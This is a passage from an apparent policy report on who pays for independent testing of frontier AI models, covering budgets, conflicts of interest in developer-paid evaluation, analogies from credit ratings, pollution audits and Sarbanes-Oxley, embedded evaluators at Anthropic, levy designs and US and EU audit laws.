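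A company's sale price is an even worse measure of spending on tests. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That is about 70 times METR's commitments, but the money would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders. OpenAI would also have owned one of its outside evaluators.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that he expects an influx of capital into the field. He isn't a neutral forecaster, because Fathom promotes a system of government-licensed evaluators that would create customers for evaluation firms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, was more doubtful. He told CNBC that the field still needs a workable business model, and asked whether an evaluator would lose customers after publishing an unfavourable report.

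### Testing budgets and AI companies' spending

The next table converts the published amounts into rough annual figures. It leaves out developers' internal testing and most small nonprofits and firms.

| Source | Published or estimated amount | Type of figure | Rough amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million, plus a $10 million loan | annual budget, and a loan over two years | $10–15 million |
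| UK AISI | just under $60–90 million | estimate of annual funding | $60–90 million |
| METR | about $71 million | commitments from donors | $24 million, if paid over three years (assumed) |
| Anthropic and Accenture | at least $1 billion each | expected spending over five years | $200–400 million, depending on overlap |
| Vals AI | $40 million | one investment round | $20 million, if it lasts two years (assumed) |

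The total is about $310 million to $550 million a year, and well over half of it comes from the agreement between Anthropic and Accenture. Without that agreement, the total is at most about $150 million.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and operating loss of $10.9 billion imply costs of $20.9 billion, or about $227 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI alone spends the higher total in about two and a half days and CAISI's annual budget in a little over an hour.

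Spending on testing is even smaller compared with the capital spending of the large technology companies, which goes mainly to data centres and their chips. Assuming they spend $700 billion a year, the total in the table is between 0.04% and 0.08% of that.

This percentage can't show whether $550 million is too little. If a company doubles its data centres to serve the same model to twice as many customers, the percentage falls by half, even though evaluators have tested the model just as thoroughly. If evaluators' salaries double, the percentage rises without any extra testing. Companies also use a data centre for years and rent part of it to businesses unrelated to frontier AI. The calculation also leaves out the developers' own tests, which could easily cost more than everything in the table.

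H.R. 9363 would add $10 million a year to CAISI's budget. That would pay for the two laboratory trials a year that METR proposes, at $3.8 million for both, and two new test suites at $2.9 million each, which is what LAB-Bench cost, with $400,000 left over. The $10 million is about 0.001% of the assumed capital spending.

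## How payment affects independence, and the alternatives

More than half of the publicly disclosed money for outside testing comes from one agreement, in which Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate Anthropic's own models. In this kind of arrangement, called developer-pays, the company being assessed chooses and pays its evaluator. Its practical advantages are that the company creating the risk bears the cost and that work can start without a new law or agency. But it may bias the findings in the company's favour, even if nobody lies.

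### How the bias arises

A developer can pick a lenient evaluator. Suppose four evaluators are equally honest, but because their methods differ, each has an independent 50% chance of passing a borderline model. A developer assigned one evaluator has a 50% chance of a pass. If it can consult all four privately and publish only the most favourable report, its chance is 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

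Evaluators also hope for more work from the same developer. If future contracts would bring in $2 million of profit, and a critical report would cut the chance of getting them from 90% to 60%, that report would cost the evaluator $600,000 in expected profit. This gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient even if the current contract pays the same fee whatever the findings. Concern for reputation is a reason to be strict, because an evaluator known for lenient reports may lose the trust of everyone else. But outsiders rarely know enough about an unreleased model to tell that a report was lenient.

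A developer has influence even over evaluators it doesn't pay, because it controls access and publication. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer sets the terms whether it hires an evaluator or invites one. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, describes contract language that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Funding evaluators from another source would remove the hope of further fees from the developer, but the developer would still control access and publication.

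### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studies the effect of this change by comparing the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came mainly on bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had weaker credit, as one would expect if the fees were the cause.

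In the 2000s the agencies rated large numbers of mortgage-backed securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are pools of debt divided into slices of different risk. It found that a leading agency often departed from its own model in ways that enlarged the top-rated slice, and that deals with larger departures later suffered worse downgrades.

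Payment alone can't explain the failure, because agencies had charged issuers for more than 30 years without one on this scale, and their models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But a small number of banks brought them most of the mortgage deals and could take that business to a rival agency, which made each bank a much more valuable client than an ordinary company issuing a bond every few years. The market for frontier AI evaluation has even fewer clients than the market for mortgage ratings did.

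More competition between evaluators may not help as long as developers choose who evaluates their models. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that ratings became more generous and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Credit ratings are eventually tested by whether borrowers repay. But if an evaluator wrongly clears a model of a rare danger, the danger may not materialise for years, so the evaluator's reputation may never suffer.

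### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories must get a yearly environmental audit from a private auditor, whom they normally choose and pay. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, that changed this system for 233 factories chosen at random from a group of 473. The rest kept the old system.

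The new system differed in several ways:

- **Assignment:** the trial assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer choose a lenient one.
- **Payment:** auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- **Checks:** technical staff from engineering colleges revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
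- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, auditors' pay also depended partly on how well their readings matched these checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest sites. Because many auditors worked under both systems at once, Duflo and colleagues could compare the same auditor's reports in each and confirm that the improvement didn't come only from better auditors.

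The trial changed assignment, payment and checks together, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Pay for accuracy began later but applied to the whole reformed group, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed between the two years. The central pool might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

Some of the package would be hard to copy for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney and get a comparable number, but two competent teams with different scaffolds can get very different scores from the same model. Checkers could still rerun a sample of the first team's tests with identical settings. This would expose invented or selectively reported results, but not a failure to try hard enough. Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. With only a handful of AI evaluators, it could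 easily give a hacking test to a biology team.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories that broke the limits, so the factories had a reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. An accurate report on an AI model has less effect if the developer can release the model anyway. The trial still strongly suggests that professional auditors can misreport on a large scale when their clients choose and pay them, and that the same auditors can report much more accurately under different rules.

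### A simulated market for AI evaluation

Nobody has run such a trial on AI evaluators, but Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which six imaginary developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. An evaluator publishes scores, and investors, a regulator and the media react to them. In some runs fixed rules determined every decision, and in others language models played the developers, investors and regulator. In the main experiment, keeping the test questions secret brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but moved them further from it on the other three.

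In a smaller experiment, the evaluator was a business that let developers pay to submit several versions of a model and keep the best score. Those that paid also learned early how new tests would be scored. Meta had done something similar in the real world, privately testing 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before it released Llama 4. Dave and colleagues cite a separate simulation in which testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

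The results mostly did not show a clear capture effect. In 30 runs with fixed rules, the market became more concentrated among large developers, but a difference that size would arise by chance about one time in five. In two runs with language models, the market became less concentrated. The prediction that developers investing in safety would gain customers also failed. One developer, Apex, gained about eight percentage points of market share while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety by about two points. Only the gap between scores and customer satisfaction changed as expected, widening slightly in both language-model runs.

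Two runs are far too few to support a conclusion, and Dave and colleagues present their simulation as a source of hypotheses. The simulation also models a different conflict of interest from the one in Gujarat. Its evaluator sells extra attempts and early information but can't soften a finding to keep a client, so it provides almost no evidence about whether Accenture or any other paid evaluator would do so.

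### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Accenture and METR both evaluate Anthropic from the inside, on very different financial terms. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, so a report that made customers distrust Claude would hurt Accenture's sales. According to Anthropic, the two companies have a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. They also develop products together for banks, hospitals and governments. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* dates that partnership to December 2025, nine months before the evaluation agreement.

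Accenture's size offers some protection. Its revenue was about $70 billion in fiscal 2025, so even if it received all of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to spend on average, that would be about 0.3% of the total. Losing one large client would hurt a nonprofit with a $5 million budget much more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve its evaluations. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the agreement is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. This additional work makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but could give it the same conflict of interest with several companies.

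On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that frontier developers should not own or govern their embedded evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. It also says that evaluators should have access equivalent to senior staff's, control over what they publish, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Accenture's joint business group appears to break the condition about other business.

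The signatories include the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Vals AI, which could gain work if developers stopped using large consulting firms. They signed in a personal capacity. Other signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no obvious commercial interest. The conditions would also bind the signatories' own organisations, including any that sell other services to developers.

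METR pays for its evaluations with its own money. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA in October 2026, reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained.

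METR's embedded team also can't share its work with colleagues. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see it. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means fewer colleagues can check the team's judgment.

CNA describes three tiers of access for evaluators at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The top tier, which includes METR, has publication rights similar to the middle tier's and employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's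 rights afterwards.

These terms followed a dispute. Anthropic's chief executive promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", but the Indian Express reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this report did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions. With new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports.

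One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but if it applied to whole organisations, it would also make a small evaluator dependent on a single developer.

METR's critics argue that independence requires more than refusing a developer's money. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* notes that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that some of its main donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk.

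METR replies that it refuses money from AI companies, which answers the concern about payment but not about shared friends and beliefs. Those ties could bias METR towards trusting Anthropic, or towards seeing more danger in AI than other experts would. A ban on hiring anyone from a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose, and a second evaluator with different donors, seem more practical.

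Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though according to Clubic it admits the comparison isn't perfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose them or send them away. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that large banks also get whole teams of examiners, while six people at Anthropic will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

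OpenAI has more control under its agreements than Anthropic has under METR's terms. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the evaluation teams and choose which employees they speak to. According to thezvi, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

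Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC story. OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may become more cautious, and changing who pays the evaluator would not prevent that.

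### Six other ways to pay

Other industries have separated payment from choice in several ways, though not always completely.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | many developers | the fund's managers |
| User fees | the developer, for each application | a government agency, which uses its own staff |
| Fees for an audit overseer | companies, according to size | the company, but the overseer inspects the auditor |
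| Regulator-ordered review | the company under review | the regulator, or the company with its approval |
| Insurance | the developer, through its premium | the insurer |
| General taxes | taxpayers | the government |

**Pooled funds** are the closest to the Gujarat system. Anthropic has stated a preference for pooled or government money since its June 2026 policy framework, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. If a fund is voluntary, developers can let others pay, and a large contributor can threaten to leave after a bad report. Compulsory payments solve both problems, but developers may still try to influence who manages the fund. An evaluator that the managers reject may also have no other source of funding. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control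 oversight, The Straits Times reports.

**User fees** have helped fund the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. In fiscal 2025 a company paid about $4.3 million for a drug application with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approved the drug. The FDA's own staff review the application, so the company can't choose a lenient reviewer. But the agency negotiates the programme with industry every five years, and it accepted deadlines for its reviews in return for the money. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need serious new warnings. FDA staff disputed the data. An AI testing agency with a 30-day deadline could face similar pressure.

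Fees can also weaken a regulator's independence if companies can choose who regulates them. US bank regulators have long drawn part of their funding from the banks they supervise. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being more lenient. Congress later abolished that office. If several bodies licensed AI evaluators and depended on fees, they could also compete by being lenient.

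**An audit overseer** checks the evaluators instead of replacing them. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Listed companies pay for it roughly in proportion to their market value, and it inspects the firms that audit them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation under standards approved by the government. This could work with many evaluators and would probably cost less than having a public body do all the testing. Each company would still choose and pay its auditor, so the original conflict would remain. Auditors can also undermine inspections. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked information about which of its audits the board would inspect.

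**Regulator-ordered reviews** target companies that already look risky. In Britain, the financial regulator can order a company to pay for a report by a "skilled person", whom the regulator either appoints or approves. A similar power over AI companies would let a government without enough experts of its own demand an outside investigation after an incident. The review fails if the reviewer treats the company as its real client. In 2014 the accounting firm PwC agreed to pay $25 million after New York's financial regulator found that it had weakened a report about a Japanese bank under pressure from the bank. The bank had commissioned that report itself for its regulators, but PwC's incentives were much the same as in a regulator-ordered review.

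**Insurers** have a reason to find problems because they pay when something goes wrong. Insurers of steam boilers have inspected boilers since the nineteenth century. But an insurer only cares about the harm that its policy covers. In the earlier example, $20 million of tests and repairs saved society $50 million on average by halving a 1% chance of harm. If the policy pays at most $500 million, the same tests and repairs save the insurer only $2.5 million on average, so it won't insist on them. Insurers also lack records of past AI catastrophes to base prices on. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry coverage.

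**General taxes** break the evaluator's financial link with developers and can pay for tests that no customer would buy. They already fund UK AISI and CAISI. But they expose evaluators to pressure from politicians instead of clients. A legislature can cut the budget each year, and a government that wants its national industry to succeed may not welcome bad news about it. The US administration's ban on CAISI publications shows that a publicly funded evaluator can lose control of its findings too.

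### A levy of 0.1%

A compulsory levy could supply a pooled fund. At 0.1% of revenue, developers with an assumed $100 billion in combined annual revenue would pay $100 million a year:

$100 billion × 0.001 = $100 million

A levy raising $100 million a year would provide ten times CAISI's annual budget, but it would cost each developer only about nine hours of revenue a year. The fund might spend $10 million on administration, $25 million on new test suites and laboratory trials, $15 million on repeating a sample of the evaluators' work, and $50 million on 50 evaluations at $1 million each (all assumed figures). By comparison, UK AISI has tested about 15 models a year. The fund would also need enough skilled evaluators and a right of access to the models, and the levy provides neither.

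At its current revenue of about $50 billion a year, OpenAI would supply half the fund's income. A 20% fall in its sales would cut that income by $10 million, so the fund would need reserves to avoid dropping evaluations in a bad year.

Exempting small companies would cost little. Suppose four large developers earn $96 billion of the total and 40 small ones earn $100 million each. If companies with less than $500 million in revenue pay nothing, the fund loses $4 million. But a company that crosses the threshold would suddenly owe $500,000, which gives it a reason to stay just below. Charging companies only on their revenue above $500 million avoids this and costs the fund another $2 million, leaving $94 million.

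A small developer that is exempt from paying should still be able to get its model tested. If the model is dangerous enough to need the tests, the fund could pay for them, since they may cost more than the developer's revenue. If small developers were also exempt from testing, one could release a model that is unusually good at biology without any tests.

A developer that gives away an open model may owe nothing under a levy on revenue, even if millions of people use the model. The government could instead charge for the computing used in training, but that would also tax research models that nobody releases, so universities would probably need an exemption.

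A levy is also difficult to apply to large technology companies, because they sell AI as part of other products. A company with $400 billion in total revenue that attributes $10 billion of it to AI models would owe $10 million under a 0.1% levy on AI revenue, or $400 million if the levy applied to all revenue. Taxing only AI revenue would encourage the company to attribute as little as possible to AI, while taxing all revenue would include its sales of advertisements and phones. Foreign developers could pay on their sales within the country, but that charge wouldn't cover models downloaded free from abroad either.

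## What legal requirements do to costs and supply

A levy would pay evaluators without requiring any developer to hire one. The laws that American states and the European Union have passed mostly impose requirements on developers instead, and leave them to find and pay for the work. The amount of testing that results depends on whether anyone has to buy it.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who has to pay for evaluation |
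|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | EU AI Act | developers, for their own tests and sometimes outside ones |
| Duty to be audited | Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | large developers, for outside auditors |
| Recognition of evaluators | California SB 813 | nobody |
| Disclosure | California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | nobody, but developers must report what they did |

Only the duties to test and to be audited create paid demand. Official recognition of evaluators makes it cheaper to find a qualified one. Suppose a hospital group is considering three evaluators, and an official list cuts the cost of vetting each one from $50,000 to $10,000. The group saves $120,000. But if it sees no need for a $500,000 evaluation, it won't buy one just because vetting costs less.

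Disclosure rules can indirectly create some demand for evaluators, because a developer may prefer hiring one to publishing a report that shows it used none. The law firm Akerman compares this approach to US securities law, which makes companies publish information and leaves the public to judge it. Akerman also says that neither California nor New York has a clear way to check whether a developer follows the safety plan it publishes.

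### The EU's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to evaluate and red-team general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty applies regardless of the developer's revenue, so it covers a start-up that trains such a model as well as OpenAI.

The Act lets developers do this testing themselves. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models as well, unless a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, such as a smaller version of it. They can also go without outside evaluators if they search early, for example through a public call open for 20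 business days, and still can't find anyone qualified.

The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but it also weakens the incentive to search hard for them. A developer that offers $50,000 for work costing $150,000 may well get no applicants. The European AI Office would then have to judge whether the offer was serious. Developers can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that they meet the Act's requirements.

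Small and medium-sized companies can get simpler procedures and exemptions from some reporting, and can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but they still have to test. This relief probably matters to few companies, because training a model on this scale usually costs many millions of dollars.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to require third-party audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

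The auditor checks whether the developer has published the required safety framework and followed it, and whether its internal controls work. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, so an audit could consist entirely of interviews and document reviews. The developer has to describe in the framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It must also report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model, though it could report that none did.

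Auditing a company against its own promises can reward it for promising less. A developer that promises 300 runs per scenario and completes 200 violates its framework, while one that promises 50 and completes 50 complies. The law lists ten subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum amount of testing. An auditor also has little to check if a policy promises only that the company "may consider" an action, a phrase Stelling and colleagues found in existing policies.

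The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may remove trade secrets and security information from the report before publishing it and sending it to the state. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

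OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports. They can easily afford the audits, and the law makes their largest competitors pay for audits too.

### Recognised evaluators in California and Connecticut

California passed SB 813 in September 2026. It lets a state agency recognise independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues explain that applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to use an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

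Evaluators have to pay for recognition before they know whether it will bring in customers. Assuming that applying costs $200,000 and each evaluation makes a profit of $50,000, an evaluator needs four additional evaluations to break even. A large consulting firm can take that risk more easily than a small nonprofit.

Connecticut's pilot programme gives companies a stronger reason to pay for evaluations. It allows up to five independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. If a company expects to pay $20 million in claims and verification would reduce that by 5%, the evidence is worth $1 million, so the company would gain by buying a $500,000 evaluation but not a $2 million one.

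### The federal bills and the White House accord

The proposed U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create more demand than any of the state laws. Like the Illinois law, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would add duties for two groups of larger developers:

| | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
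| Large | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | annual compliance audit |
| Very large | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | annual audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The IVO would have to report at least every six months. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that followed a weak framework could therefore pass its audit but fail its IVO assessment. The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for a softer version first.

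The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* points out that developers would still choose their own IVO. But an IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would give IVOs a reason to be strict even when a client would prefer leniency, but it could also discourage new IVOs from entering the market, since no assessment is guaranteed to catch every danger.

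The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in a House committee in September. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Lori Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, was rewriting it and might proceed without her co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte. Her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. It would also let stricter state laws stand, while the original would have barred states from imposing new audit duties. Trahan had published a summary by late November but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

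Like other pending bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, is drafting a separate testing and audit bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

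The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, creates no legal demand for audits. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, but NDTV Profit describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company may spend substantial sums to keep its promise, but an audit firm can't rely on that spending when deciding how many people to hire.

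### The burden by company size

Some audit costs, such as learning how the client's safety process works, don't depend on the client's size. If every audit cost $2 million, the burden would vary by client size as follows.

| Developer's annual revenue | Audit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 4% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $5 billion | 0.04% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% |

Illinois's threshold exempts the companies for which the audit would cost more than 0.4% of revenue. But revenue can be a misleading measure of what a developer can afford. A company at the lower federal threshold might earn only about $17 million a year, so a $2 million audit would cost 12% of its revenue. The same company would spend at least $333 million a year on AI development, though, and the audit would add only 0.6% to that.

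As with a levy, companies just below the threshold have a reason to stay there. A company that makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue needs $10 million more revenue to pay for a $2 million audit. This incentive is unlikely to matter much for frontier developers, whose revenue can grow by nearly 50% in a quarter.

The greater problem is that the thresholds exempt smaller companies and models trained with less computing. In Illinois, a company with $400 million in revenue could train a model above 10²⁶ operations without paying for an audit. It would have to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the results of any risk assessment. If it trained the model with slightly less computing, it wouldn't have to publish those facts either. A small company's dangerous biology model could therefore escape all these American duties,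 though the EU would require testing if the company offered the model there and the training exceeded 10²⁵ operations.

The FRONTIER Act could leave out more models over time because it would let the government raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, officials would need a new law to cover them.

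### Official cost estimates and their critics

Most published estimates of what AI rules cost concern ordinary uses of AI. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a "high-risk" system costing €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants, would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work. Outside verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these equal 5% to 9% of the system's cost.

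The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, put the total cost much higher, at €31 billion over five years, in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). It said that a business with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's supporting study replied in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the high figures assumed companies had no quality controls to begin with and applied costs meant for high-risk systems far too widely.

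Neither side was estimating the cost of testing a frontier model. The Commission's highest figure for verification is less than the cost of the 1,000 agent runs in the earlier example. Its percentages don't apply to frontier models either, because a model that costs $1 billion to develop doesn't need 5,000 times as much testing as one that costs $200,000.

CCIA, a technology trade group, estimated in 2025 that replacing US state AI laws with federal rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, including many that don't concern frontier models. By comparison, ten developers each paying $2 million a year for an audit would spend $180 million over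 nine years.

Developers could still have to pay for similar audits in several states. If five states each required a separate $2 million audit every year, a developer would pay $10 million annually to answer much the same questions. Illinois partly avoids this by letting developers comply through a federal law with equivalent or stricter requirements, once the state has approved that law for the purpose.

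### What the Sarbanes-Oxley audits cost

A closer precedent for the Illinois audit is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Section 404 requires listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to check those controls.

The official estimate was far too low for large companies. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expected the work to cost an average of $91,000 a year per company, excluding the auditor's fee. Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. About $1.3 million of that was the auditor's fee, leaving roughly $3.1 million for the work covered by the SEC's estimate. The surveyed companies averaged about $5 billion in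 revenue, so they weren't typical, and their managers had an interest in emphasising the cost.

Costs fell with experience, and the association's survey average was down to $2.9 million by the third year. In 2007 regulators let auditors concentrate on the controls most likely to fail, and SEC staff later found that average costs had dropped from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Part of this decline came from narrower audits rather than from companies and auditors becoming more efficient.

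Smaller companies carried a heavier burden. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion. Those fees covered the whole financial audit, not just the controls. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and below the $75 million threshold and found that compliance led companies to report earnings more cautiously but reduced the market value of small firms.

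Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the outside check in 2010, but the exemption has drawbacks. A 2013 GAO report found that exempt companies corrected their published accounts more often than companies that had to have the check, though the two groups also differed in size and other ways. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found signs that some companies stayed small to avoid the rules, for example by investing less and paying more to shareholders.

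If AI audits followed the same path, a $2 million audit would cost about $1.3 million by the third year. The drop might well be smaller, because accounting controls change slowly enough for an auditor to reuse much of last year's work, while an AI developer may replace its models and safeguards several times between audits. AI auditing also lacks a profession with training and standards on the scale that financial audits had from the start.

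### When the duty comes before the auditors

Suppose ten developers must get an audit each year, but the existing firms have staff for only six thorough ones. The developers can bid up the price of the six, or the firms can accept all ten and give each client 60% of the time it needs. New firms can also enter the market if they expect enough work to recover their hiring and training costs.

Legal requirements will probably raise the price of evaluations at first, because developers can't choose to skip them. The extra spending may not produce more testing for some time, because experienced evaluators are scarce.

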